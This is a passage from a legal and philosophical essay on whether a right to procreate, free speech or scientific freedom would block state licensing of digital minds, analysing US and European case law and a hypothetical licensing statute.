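Conklin replies by extending a 2016 argument by Hickey, Rieder and Earl that lowering human birth rates, without coercion, is one of the most effective ways to prevent a climate catastrophe. She says superbeneficiaries would pose a similar threat to themselves. They would need energy and rare earth metals, their hardware would wear out quickly, and they would depend on power grids that fires and floods can destroy. Creating ever more of them would use up the resources they need to survive and speed up a catastrophe that also endangers humans. She concludes that any duty to create them is weaker than the duty to refrain, perhaps temporarily.

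This is a good argument against a duty to create as many digital minds as possible, but it does not show that the right number is zero. Conklin says that even a sustainable population would eventually run out of materials because recycling is so poor, but that prediction about industry may be wrong. Scarcity could also support the other side, because if a superbeneficiary really got more happiness than a human being from the same energy, a utilitarian would have a reason to give it the energy.

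A more basic reply denies that any such duty exists. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favors making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. This fits most people's view that a couple who decide against having children wrong nobody. It is harder to explain why it would be wrong for the same couple to create a child who would be miserable, and philosophers still disagree about how to justify the difference.

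Even someone who accepts the duty has little reason to oppose a licence. Caviola and Saad's participants mostly doubted that digital minds with more than a thousand times a human being's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare in the first ten years, so the duty is not yet urgent. Bostrom and Shulman also observe that, on theories which count total welfare, happiness in the distant future matters as much as happiness now. On such a theory, spending a year checking that a new kind of mind is happy would sacrifice very little welfare, and it could prevent a mistake that would do great harm if copied a billion times.

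## Free speech and scientific freedom as other grounds against licensing

American courts protect companies' speech, so a company that cannot claim a right to procreate might still object that requiring a licence to create digital minds censors it. A scientist who builds a mind to study it, not to be its parent, might object that the requirement violates the freedom to do research. These objections could be powerful, because judges distrust rules that require permission before speaking more than almost any other kind of regulation. But they help the creator only if making a mind counts as speech or as legally protected research.

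### Prior restraint of speech

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a law that let judges shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance if they found it "malicious, scandalous and defamatory". Officials had used the law against Jay Near's weekly paper, which accused the Minneapolis authorities of tolerating gangsters. Anyone Near had libelled could sue him, but the state could not silence the paper in advance. The majority allowed exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

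Justice Brennan (1965), in *Freedman v. Maryland*, set out the conditions under which a state may license films. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without doing so, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Brennan thought that a censor, whose business is to censor, may care less about free expression than a court does. He therefore required the censor to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The censor must also either grant the licence or go to court to stop the showing within a short fixed period, and the court must then decide promptly. Maryland's system met none of these conditions. The exhibitor had to start the lawsuit, and he could not show the film until he won. In the only reported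 case that showed how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and the film was cleared on appeal after six.

If creating a digital mind were speech, a licence for it could hardly meet these conditions. The state would have to prove its case against creating each mind quickly, without an agreed test for machine suffering. A developer could also challenge the law without applying for a licence, as the exhibitor did.

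But Brennan's conditions apply to officials who judge the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not impose them on a city that required a permit for any park event with more than fifty people, because the rule applied to a picnic as much as to a political rally. The city only had to give its officials adequate standards and let refused applicants go to court.

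A rule that kept AI research secret would face a harder test. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restrictions on dangerous AI, but they expect courts to allow such a rule only where publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Their only example of a court blocking publication on this ground is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A paper that explained how to build a mind that suffers would harm no mind until somebody followed the instructions, so courts would probably not let a state suppress it.

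### The O'Brien test

People can also express themselves by what they do. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for destroying it. Under the Court's test, the government may restrict expressive conduct if the rule is within its constitutional power and furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing the message. The rule must also limit expression no more than that interest requires. The government said it wanted men to keep their cards because this helped the draft run smoothly, a reason that applied whether or not a man burned his card in protest.

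The test applies only to conduct that expresses something. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026) says that under the usual American standard, from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), the person must intend to convey a message that an audience would recognise. Most creators of digital minds would not meet this standard. For example, a firm that runs ten thousand digital bookkeepers does not run them to convey a message.

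An artist might have a free speech claim against licensing. Suppose she runs a lonely digital mind in a gallery as a comment on city life, and visitors understand the point. A general licensing law would still apply to her for the same reason it applies to everyone else, which is concern for the minds. She would probably lose if the state had evidence of danger. But the Supreme Court has held that a government defending a law that burdens speech in this way must show that the harms are real and not merely conjectural. The weak evidence about machine sentience might therefore make the law hard to defend.

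In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a man who sold dogfighting videos challenged a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. The Supreme Court struck down that law but left the laws against dogfighting in place. A film of a suffering digital mind might likewise be protected speech even if making the mind suffer were a crime.

### Computer code as speech

Those who think the First Amendment protects the creation of AI systems often cite cases about encryption. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption software. Posting a program's source code (the version programmers write and read) on the internet usually counted as exporting it. The law professor Robert Post (2000) points out that the regulations did not seek to stop the export of printed books containing the same code.

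Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. According to the legal website Lawfare, the State Department refused him permission to share the code and the academic paper describing it. He won in the federal appeals court for the western states in 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher held that the rules amounted to a licensing scheme that burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. But Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* notes that the court stressed that not all software is expression. The decision is also not binding, because the court agreed to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

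Peter Junger, who taught law in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs to show his students how computers work. A trial court found that source code was not expressive enough to deserve First Amendment protection, but the appeals court disagreed in 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate with one another. The court added that judges should consider what code can do when weighing the government's interest in regulating it.

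That qualification has mattered more than the victory. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), Judge Newman accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting a DVD-decryption program, because the order targeted what the program did. *Pure Speech or Expressive Conduct*, an article on these cases, found that one court had treated source code as pure speech and others as expressive conduct, which receives weaker protection. Mark and Scher report that courts have since upheld restrictions on exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions and on sharing files for making untraceable guns.

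The most useful case for supporters of licensing may be *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), in which a federal appeals court upheld a registration requirement for the sellers of a program that told customers when to buy and sell. Customers were supposed to obey its signals without thinking about them. The court did not regard the signals as communication that the First Amendment protects, although they were words.

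### Publishing, training, running and output

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code. A law on digital minds might restrict publication, but it might instead restrict training a model, running a mind, or what the mind says. The case for protecting each of these is different.

A laboratory that publishes a paper and the program it uses for training is doing what Bernstein did. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that a system acquires in training and uses to produce its output, because nobody can discuss trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architectural drawings may be expressive although its lift shafts and fire exits are not.

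Their argument from unreadability is too quick. Nobody can read the groove of a vinyl record either, but a state could not ban a record on that ground. The record is protected because a performer put a song into it and a listener can get it out. A model's weights may preserve something of what its developers meant to express, though much less directly. A better reason to treat the weights of a digital mind differently is that publishing them would let any stranger run the mind and do anything to it. A law against publishing them would target what the file does, as the order in *Corley* did. It would also protect the mind and, for a brain emulation, the person whose brain was copied.

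Training a model has some claim to protection as speech, though a weaker one than publishing a paper. FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free expression, argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, adjust a model and write its standing instructions. A developer who trains a model only on the works of the Stoics, to show people how a Stoic would answer them, is doing something like editing an anthology. A state could not forbid this merely because it disliked Stoicism, but a licence requirement for any training likely to produce a sentient system would apply whichever philosophers the developer chose. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI systems learn their own code instead of receiving it from programmers, which makes it harder to treat the finished system as its developers' speech.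 And if a subject with interests already exists during training, as in Emma's case, the developers are also acting on that subject.

Running a mind has the weakest claim to protection as speech. A laboratory that starts a mind has not yet communicated with anyone, and many minds would work for years without addressing the public. A mind must run before it can speak, as an opponent of licensing might point out, but a child must also exist before it can talk, and people don't regard conceiving a child as an exercise of free speech.

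The mind's output raises a separate question because it consists largely of words and pictures that people want to read and see. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected disturbing speech, including flag burning and lies about military honours, and that judges should not abandon the principle because chatbots frighten people. Salib would put AI outputs into less protected categories, which would leave lawmakers significant discretion over safety. Licensing only minds whose opinions the government liked would be unconstitutional on TechFreedom's view, and should be on any view. A requirement that a mind have enough memory to function without distress would not restrict its opinions.

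### Whose speech is at stake

Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, distinguishes three possible holders of speech rights when a government regulates a chatbot: the AI system, its users and its developers. Each would give opponents of licensing a different argument.

Brown doubts that current AI systems could have speech rights of their own. He describes a popular view that they are not conscious, cannot reflect on what they say and have no interests for a right to protect. He also cites Butlin and Viebahn's argument that language models cannot even make assertions, because making an assertion requires being able to suffer sanctions. A faulty thermometer, for example, is not harmed when people stop trusting it.

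Brown's reasons for denying a right to speak would not apply to a digital mind with interests, such as Emma, if she exists. She could reflect on her words, and losing people's trust would be bad for her, so a law that stopped her from speaking would need a justification. But her right would begin only when she came into existence, so OpenMind could not have used it to demand permission to create her. It would mainly restrict OpenMind, whose engineers delete the opinions they dislike.

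Users have the best-established claim, because freedom of expression includes a right to receive information. Brown reports that Cass Sunstein relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) to argue that a restriction on speech needs justification if listeners want to hear it, even when the speaker has no constitutional rights. In that case the government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to a conference. The academics had First Amendment interests at stake, but they lost because the Court accepted the government's reason for the refusal without weighing it against those interests. They also wanted to hear a particular man with known views, and it would be much harder to claim a right to hear from a mind that nobody has created.

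Developers could rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that social media companies make expressive choices when they decide what to display. Brown accepts that the same reasoning might cover a company's decisions about what its chatbot may say, though he notes that users may not understand a guardrail as a message. The argument is awkward for a company that claims to have created a mind, because the company would have to treat the mind's words as its own speech rather than the mind's, and so admit that it controls what the mind says. The company could reply that an editor speaks through a newspaper whose columnists have their own opinions, but columnists can resign, and a digital mind may be unable to.

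### Rulings on AI and speech since 2025

The best-known ruling on chatbots came after a teenage boy in Florida killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, blamed his interactions with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters, and sued its developer, Character Technologies. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Courthouse News quotes her complaint that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind the chatbot.)

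Conway's ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. Middle Tennessee State University reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and that she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. FIRE criticised her First Amendment analysis as cursory. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The case concerned liability after a death, whereas a law requiring approval before a chatbot could produce output would raise the much harder question of prior restraint.

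In 2026 companies and campaigners challenged several state laws, with mixed results. Montana bans distributing a deceptive AI-made image or recording of a candidate without a disclosure in the 60 days before voting starts. A political committee mailed out AI-made images of Republican candidates with Pride flags, and in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters blocked the state from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer. According to the Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, she found that the law treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked or praised a candidate, which probably made it viewpoint discrimination. Her order covers only the plaintiffs, so the law remains in force for everyone else.

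Other challengers lost at an early stage. In August 2026 Judge Davila refused to suspend California's rules on personalised social media feeds for minors while TikTok, Meta and YouTube contest them (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, failed to get a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images of people suspended. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the court faulted the company for waiting almost three months to sue and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Techdirt expects a higher court to strike the law down, partly because it covers images that people make of themselves.

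The ruling most relevant to proposals like Birch's concerns disclosure. California requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, and xAI sued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law, but he warned that xAI might still win. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. The result then depends on which test the judge applies. A requirement to publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product usually passes under the most lenient test. Bernal used a stricter test for commercial speech, under which the state must not demand more than it needs. The case is now before the federal appeals court.

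Some of the transparency norms in Birch's proposed code would be more likely than others to survive a free speech challenge. An American court would probably let a state require a company to report how many systems it runs. A duty to warn customers that a system may be sentient would be more vulnerable. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, and scientists disagree at least as much about machine sentience. So a warning requirement, which looks like the least burdensome part of a licence, might be the easiest to challenge on free speech grounds. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring confidential reports to inspectors instead of public statements, although confidentiality would not remove every objection to compelled speech.

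The federal government has meanwhile returned to export controls, which it used against Bernstein. An executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model. The think tank argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing system in practice. In a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the policy analyst Dean Ball responded by calling for test cases to show that creating, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression. Courts would probably treat these acts separately, since distributing a model resembles Bernstein's case much more closely than using one does.

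### Robertson's right to research

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for a laboratory at Harvard, imposed a moratorium on some experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. Scientists complained of censorship. The following year, before he wrote about parents, Robertson published *The Scientist's Right to Research*, which argued that the First Amendment protects research as well as publication. He reasoned that if the state may not stop people from publishing ideas, it should not be able to stop them from producing those ideas, since a government that feared a discovery could otherwise ban the experiment.

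The argument does not make every experiment lawful. Robertson distinguished a scientist's choice of what to investigate from the choice of how to investigate it. A state may regulate methods that endanger people or violate their rights, but it may not forbid research because it dislikes the knowledge that might result. Similarly, it may regulate the time and place of a demonstration but not its message.

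Critics have disputed the step from protecting publication to protecting production. Speech requires many things, including food, travel and money, and the First Amendment does not protect them all. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a man who wanted to visit Cuba to inform himself about it. It noted that barring unauthorized entry to the White House also limits what people can find out, but does not violate their freedom of speech. Sunstein's conclusion that there is no right to clone for research fits this view. The animal rights lawyer Gary Francione argued in 1987 that the case for a free market in ideas does not justify giving experiments the same protection as scientific discussion.

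The philosopher Hans Jonas raised a more basic difficulty in 1976. He argued that freedom of thought deserves nearly absolute protection because thinking alone does nothing to anybody. But modern scientists learn by acting on the world, often on a large scale, so their freedom must have the same limits as other action.

These criticisms weaken the idea that experiments have the same protection as speech, but they don't refute Robertson's best point, which is that a ban aimed at knowledge itself is censorship, whatever form it takes. Suppose a government forbade independent researchers to test commercial AI systems for signs of sentience because it feared that a positive result would embarrass the industry. The tests might involve only asking questions and measuring what happens inside the model. The ban would be wrong under Robertson's argument, and most people who reject a general right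 to experiment would also oppose it.

### Scientific freedom in European and United Nations law

The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention research. Article 10 protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas", and the European Court of Human Rights uses it to protect academics. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), Swiss courts had forbidden a researcher to say publicly that food from microwave ovens was dangerous to health. The Court found a violation. The ban did not cover his experiments, so the case protected the announcement of results and not the research itself.

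Article 10 also permits prior restraint more readily than the First Amendment does. It lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), which concerned newspaper reports of a former spy's memoirs, the Court held that the Convention does not forbid prior restraints as such, although their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny". A European regulator that reviewed what a digital mind published would have to meet that standard, but Article 10 might not apply to a review of how the mind lived.

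The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union goes further, providing in Article 13 that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Under its official explanations, this freedom must be exercised with regard to human dignity and may be limited as Article 10 of the Convention allows. The Charter also prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, so its drafters plainly did not think that free research included every way of making a new person.

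Conditions on permission to operate can still breach Article 13. A 2017 Hungarian law let a foreign university stay only if it taught students in its home country and that country had a treaty with Hungary. The rules threatened the Central European University in Budapest. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that they violated academic freedom and other obligations. A licensing law for digital minds could fail for a similar reason if its conditions had no real connection to the minds' welfare or to public safety.

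Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, requires states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". In a 2020 general comment, the committee that monitors the treaty said this freedom includes the choice of methods, which makes it broader than Robertson's version. The committee also endorsed precaution where research might cause serious or irreversible harm, and the treaty allows legal limits that promote the general welfare. General comments do not bind states, and the United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

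### Experiments that create a being with interests

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain design can feel pain. She could study theories of consciousness or examine the design's parts separately. Instead, she proposes to build the whole mind, run it, and do things to it that would hurt if it could feel pain.

Under Robertson's distinction, her question is protected but her method is not. She might reply that only this method would answer the question, so banning it bans the knowledge. But the same is true of many experiments that nobody thinks she should be free to do. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service observed the course of syphilis in hundreds of Black men in Alabama while withholding treatment. Doctors could perhaps learn some things only that way, but the rules that now forbid such studies are not censorship.

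Digital minds make the problem sharper because the experiment creates its own subject, whereas in most research on people the subject exists beforehand and can refuse. Jonas wrote that experimenting on inanimate things raises no moral questions, but that the search for knowledge loses this innocence once the subject can feel. When a researcher tries to create a digital mind, nobody knows whether it can feel until she has finished, and if it can, she has already done the harm.

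Laws on comparable research already require permission in advance. In Britain, a scientist doing a painful experiment on a mouse needs a personal licence, a project licence and a licensed establishment, and officials weigh the expected harm to the animals against the likely benefit. British law also requires a licence for research on human embryos, whose moral status people dispute, and generally forbids researchers from growing them beyond fourteen days. Scientists complain about the paperwork, but these licences have not ended free inquiry in British universities.

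The legal scholar Philip Hamburger thinks some of this supervision goes too far. In 2004 he compared American rules under which university boards approve research on human subjects to the licensing of the press in seventeenth-century England. His objection is strongest when the research consists of talking to people, since a historian's interview is itself speech. It would apply to a rule that made researchers seek permission before questioning an existing digital mind that was willing to answer. It does not apply to creating a mind, whether the creator wants to hurt it or hopes it will be happy.

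Metzinger's proposed moratorium comes closer to violating scientific freedom, because it would ban some research for its aim. But he wants to prevent the creation of conscious systems, and his plan would fund research about them. A statute based on his proposal would regulate a method if it covered only running systems. If it also covered theoretical papers that might help somebody build a conscious system, it would suppress ideas, and both American and European judges would have good reason to reject that part.

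Publishing therefore has the strongest protection of the four acts, at least when it consists of papers and code that people can read. A mind's output comes next, and its protection could become just as strong if courts accept that the output is speech. But that protection restricts what officials may do about the mind's words and gives nobody a right to create the mind. Training has some protection where the developer's choices express something, and running a mind has hardly any. This order is a problem for regulators, because a researcher could lawfully publish complete instructions for making a mind that nobody may lawfully run without permission, and people in other countries could follow them.

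## What kinds of licensing would be justified if the right applied

Running a digital mind has hardly any protection as speech or research, so the objection to licensing has to rest on the right to procreate. Suppose that people have a right to procreate that resists requirements of prior permission, that creating a digital mind falls within it, and that the creator holds it. The objector must still show that the case for licensing is too weak to override the right. Whether it is too weak depends a great deal on the licence. European judges have already had to decide what kinds of permission a state may demand from people who want to marry.

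### Permission to marry

Article 12 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to marry and the right to found a family in the same sentence. In 2005, to prevent sham marriages, the British government began requiring many foreign nationals to get a certificate from the Home Secretary before marrying. Couples who married in the Church of England did not need one. The fee reached £295 for each foreign partner, when the ordinary charges for a wedding were £103.50. At first officials looked mainly at how long an applicant had permission to stay in Britain, and did not check whether the relationship was genuine. They approved about 86% of the 14,787 applications they dealt with in the first fourteen months. Baroness Hale, one of the judges who heard a British challenge to the scheme, took the high approval rate as a sign that the scheme caught far too many people.

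Osita Iwu, a Nigerian living in Northern Ireland, was not allowed to work and could not afford the fee for permission to marry Sinead O'Donoghue, so the Home Office refused his application. They got a certificate a year later, after friends helped them pay. In *O'Donoghue and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated Article 12. The Court thought that requiring people to apply was "not inherently objectionable", but that the scheme impaired the essence of the right because it excluded whole categories of people without considering their relationships and charged a fee that needy applicants could not afford. By then the government was refunding fees to poor applicants, but the Court thought that having to find the money first could still deter people from marrying.

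On this reasoning, a state could require people to apply before creating a digital mind, but its officials would have to ask about something relevant to the licence's purpose. Lord Bingham, with whom the Court largely agreed, had objected that an applicant's immigration status had no bearing on whether a marriage was genuine. Similarly, a creator's nationality has no bearing on whether a digital mind will suffer. The ruling on fees matters because most proposals are designed for companies. A fee that is trivial for a company could stop an individual from applying, so the regulator should waive it in advance for people who cannot pay.

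The European Court of Human Rights' *Delecolle v. France* (2018) concerned a permission to marry that depended on the applicant's own circumstances. Roger Delecolle, a widower in his seventies with about €6 million, was under a court order that gave a supervisor control over his major financial decisions. He needed her permission, or a judge's, to marry a friend he had known since 1996. The supervisor refused because she herself had known Delecolle for only a few months. The judge commissioned a social inquiry and a report from a psychiatrist, who found him able to consent to marriage but unable to deal with its financial consequences. After hearing Delecolle and his daughter, the judge also refused. Delecolle lost every appeal in France and died in 2016, and his partner continued the case.

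The Court found no violation, by six votes to one. It relied on Delecolle's limited legal capacity and on the quality of the procedure, which had included an individual inquiry, reasoned decisions, a hearing and appeals. Cojocariu (2018), a human rights lawyer, criticised the Court for examining the procedure instead of the justification for stopping the marriage. Judge Nussberger wrote in her dissent that "even if he was heard, he was not listened to". She thought the state should have had to show that the refusal was necessary, and pointed out that his supervisor would still have controlled his will and any large gifts after the wedding.

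Nussberger had the better argument, because a fair hearing does little for an applicant if the reason for refusing him is weak. *Delecolle* is also a poor precedent for refusing a competent adult, since the Court distinguished him from people with full legal capacity, such as the couple in *O'Donoghue*. But the French courts were protecting Delecolle from himself, and a state can usually justify more interference to protect somebody else, as a licence to create a digital mind would.

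### Whether liability afterwards would do as well

Two organisations that intervened in *O'Donoghue* argued that Britain did not need to check marriages in advance, because it could refuse residence to anyone whose marriage later proved to be a sham. The European Court of Human Rights still accepted prior checks in principle. Checking afterwards can also do more damage. In a Greek case, the state annulled a man's marriage to his former wife's sister after about ten years, although officials had raised no objection when the couple announced it, and the Court found a violation. A state that discovered an illegal digital mind after ten years would have an even harder problem, because it could not undo the mind's creation with a legal ruling.

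Supporters of licensing appeal to four interests, and liability protects some of them much better than others. The welfare of the created mind is the hardest to protect after the fact, because a creator can copy or delete the mind unseen. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine private hardware, report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection, though they add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. Speed would also make monitoring harder, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through more than eighty years between monthly inspections.

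Liability would work better if the law made creators keep a log and a stored copy of every mind. A court might then order a creator to restart a mind it had wrongly deleted, although *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* leaves open what counts as death for a being that can be restored from storage with its memories. Neither the log nor the copy would help a mind whose design makes its life miserable, so the case for requiring approval before creation is strongest for such minds.

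Liability is enough to protect public safety when the damage is modest and the creator can pay for it, but not when the damage exceeds everything the creator owns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats as open both who should be liable for what AI agents do and whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that has crossed its border. Bostrom and Shulman point out that punishment may not deter digital minds, because legal penalties depend on individuals fearing them and designers could create groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal. They suggest aiming penalties at the creators instead. These problems are good reasons to test dangerous designs in advance, but they apply equally to powerful software that nobody regards as a mind, and barely at all to a digital infant with an infant's abilities.

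Political equality is a reason for licensing only if digital minds can vote. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, without regulation, "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run" could override the values of existing electorates. Holding creators liable afterward cannot reverse an election, which is a reason to regulate in advance. But one additional voter does not threaten a democracy, so this interest justifies limiting the number of digital minds created and gives officials no reason to question a couple who want one child.

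Liability works best for costs to other people. The law already makes parents support their children, and it could make creators pay for the hardware that runs the minds they create and repay any public money spent on those minds. This would fail only if a creator ran out of money, a problem that compulsory insurance could largely solve.

### A hypothetical statute

Suppose a parliament passes a law that nobody may run a digital mind unless a regulator has approved its design. The statute sets the criteria for approval. The mind must be able to stop work and to report distress to someone outside its creator's control, and the design must pass listed safety tests. Anyone who wants to run an approved design must also submit a welfare plan saying who will pay for the hardware, who may switch the mind off, and who will take over if the creator dies or goes bankrupt. The fee is £300. The regulator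 must give a decision with reasons within 60 days, and a refused applicant can appeal to a court.

Under *O'Donoghue*, the flat fee would violate Article 12 for anyone who could not afford it, so parliament adds a waiver. Whether the rest of the statute complies with Article 12 depends on who is applying.

#### A couple

If a married couple wanted to raise one digital child, the welfare plan would probably pass under Robertson's theory. It concerns how the couple will treat a child who exists, so the non-identity problem does not arise, and it resembles the conditions that Robertson suggested for costly fertility procedures. The design criteria are more doubtful, because they do raise the non-identity problem and the state has little evidence of which designs cause suffering. But Parfit's principle about quality of life also applies, since the couple could easily choose another design.

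The statute would probably satisfy Article 8 because it has a legitimate aim and a regulator would consider the couple's application individually. The couple might argue that registration and inspection would be fairer to them, but in *S.H. and Others v. Austria* the European Court of Human Rights said that the central question was whether the legislature had exceeded its margin of appreciation, not whether a different solution might have struck a fairer balance. The essence of the Article 12 right would survive if the regulator approved a reasonable choice of designs, because the couple could still found a family with any of them.

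The state would find American strict scrutiny harder to satisfy, because it would have to show that less restrictive rules could not protect the child. The couple could instead propose registration, stored logs and, if it could be built, Bostrom and Shulman's forgetful inspector. They could add that the parents of a human baby do not have to submit a plan. The state's best answer is that midwives, neighbours and teachers see a human child, while a digital child might never meet anyone except its parents. A court might accept this as a reason for the welfare plan. It would probably reject the design criteria on the present evidence, unless it decided that the statute did not significantly interfere with the couple's choice and so did not need strict scrutiny.

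American courts would apply rational basis review only if they denied that the right was fundamental. The licensing statute would easily pass that test, since a legislature can reasonably worry about cruelty that nobody can see.

#### A company

Even if a company that wants to run 100,000 minds as bookkeepers holds the right, the state can meet Robertson's burden more easily against it than against a couple. The state can look at how the company has treated its existing minds, while most couples have no record to examine. The company also decides how hard its minds work.

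The company would have little chance under either article of the Convention. Running digital bookkeepers is not an important part of anyone's identity, and a company that can still create minds from approved designs has not lost the essence of any right. The fee would be trivial for it. Strict scrutiny would still be a real obstacle for the state, which would have no test for suffering whoever applied. But a mistake in one design would affect 100,000 minds, so the state could argue more convincingly that inspections would come too late. If the company sued on behalf of customers who wanted to be parents, the court would have to consider their claims as it would the couple's.

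#### A digital mind

Emma, the emulation built for work, applies to run one copy of herself. A 60-day limit for a decision would be reasonable for a human applicant. If Emma ran a thousand times faster than a brain, 60 days would be about 164 years for her, so the regulator should decide fast minds' applications sooner, perhaps with digital staff. The fee could also shut her out. If the law did not let her own money, she could not pay it, just as Iwu could not pay because the law did not let him work.

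The design criteria might bar Emma from ever having a copy, however content she was with her life, if the regulator would not approve her design today. That would be very like the blanket exclusion in *O'Donoghue*, and the state would in effect be telling her that it would prefer minds like her not to exist. The statute should let her offer her own life as evidence, though it could still limit how many copies she makes.

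Enforcement could be much more intrusive for a digital mind than for a human being. Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI might create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them, so regulations may have to cover harms that occur entirely in its private thoughts. Because searching a mind is worse than searching a house, an Article 8 court should require specific evidence before officials search Emma's mind, even if it accepts routine inspections of a company's servers.

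The table gives the likely results for the statute with the fee waiver.

| Test | Couple raising one digital child | Company running 100,000 minds | Digital mind making one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson's burden of proof | Welfare plan passes, design criteria doubtful | Probably passes | Welfare plan passes, design criteria doubtful |
| Article 8 proportionality | Probably passes | Passes | Probably passes if searches need evidence |
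| Article 12 essence | Passes if there is a choice of designs | Passes | Fails unless the time limit and design criteria allow for the applicant |
| Strict scrutiny | Design criteria probably fail, welfare plan might pass | Uncertain | Design criteria probably fail |
| Rational basis review | Passes | Passes | Passes |

### Licences for creators, designs and facilities, and a total ban

For individuals, a licence for the creator is the most troubling kind, because it invites officials to judge private lives, as the Polish court did when it refused a prisoner permission to marry. A rule that examined only a couple's plan and insurance would largely avoid this problem. Creator licences are much less objectionable for companies, because a regulator can check a company's finances and past breaches without judging anyone's private life.

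Approving designs is less personal than vetting applicants, and one decision can serve thousands of them, so a couple who chose an approved design would hardly notice the requirement. Since nobody can yet test for machine suffering, the criteria should cover features that a regulator can check, such as whether a mind's complaints reach an outsider.

Facility licences would put most of the burden on data centres. They suit safety rules and record-keeping, and they do not require the state to assess parents or minds. In *S.H.*, the Court counted Austria's similar limits on who could provide treatment among the law's safeguards. Facility licences would not, however, cover minds that people ran at home.

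If the right applied, a total ban would fail Robertson's test and strict scrutiny unless the state had strong evidence that nearly every digital mind would suffer or endanger others. It would probably also impair the essence of the Article 12 right, because it would leave no permitted design. Article 8 might allow a short ban. *S.H.* gives a complete ban only limited support, because Austria had left other methods open and the Court said states must keep such a fast-changing area under review. A moratorium with a fixed end and regular review of the evidence would therefore be easier to defend than a permanent ban.

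### Features that would make a licence fail

Vague criteria would be a serious defect under every test except perhaps Robertson's, which is a moral theory and does not address how laws are drafted. Hale complained that applicants for marriage certificates could not tell from the legislation how likely they were to succeed. In another British case, a man and his daughter-in-law could marry only if their former spouses died or Parliament passed a special Act for them. The Court gave the possibility of a special Act no weight, partly because the process was costly and followed no discernible rules. A power to license digital minds "in the public interest" would likewise leave applicants unable to predict the outcome.

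A licensing scheme can sometimes be justified without individual assessment. The lack of it counted against the British certificate scheme and the policy in *Dickson*, but *S.H.* allows absolute rules. A state can probably forbid a type of mind without exceptions if it has good reasons and leaves other types available. But it should not exclude a class of creators, such as single people or emulations, without considering what each one proposes to do.

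Moral disapproval alone would not justify a complete ban under Article 8, and under Robertson's theory it would not justify any restriction. It might be enough under rational basis review, although a legislature would be wiser to rely on welfare.

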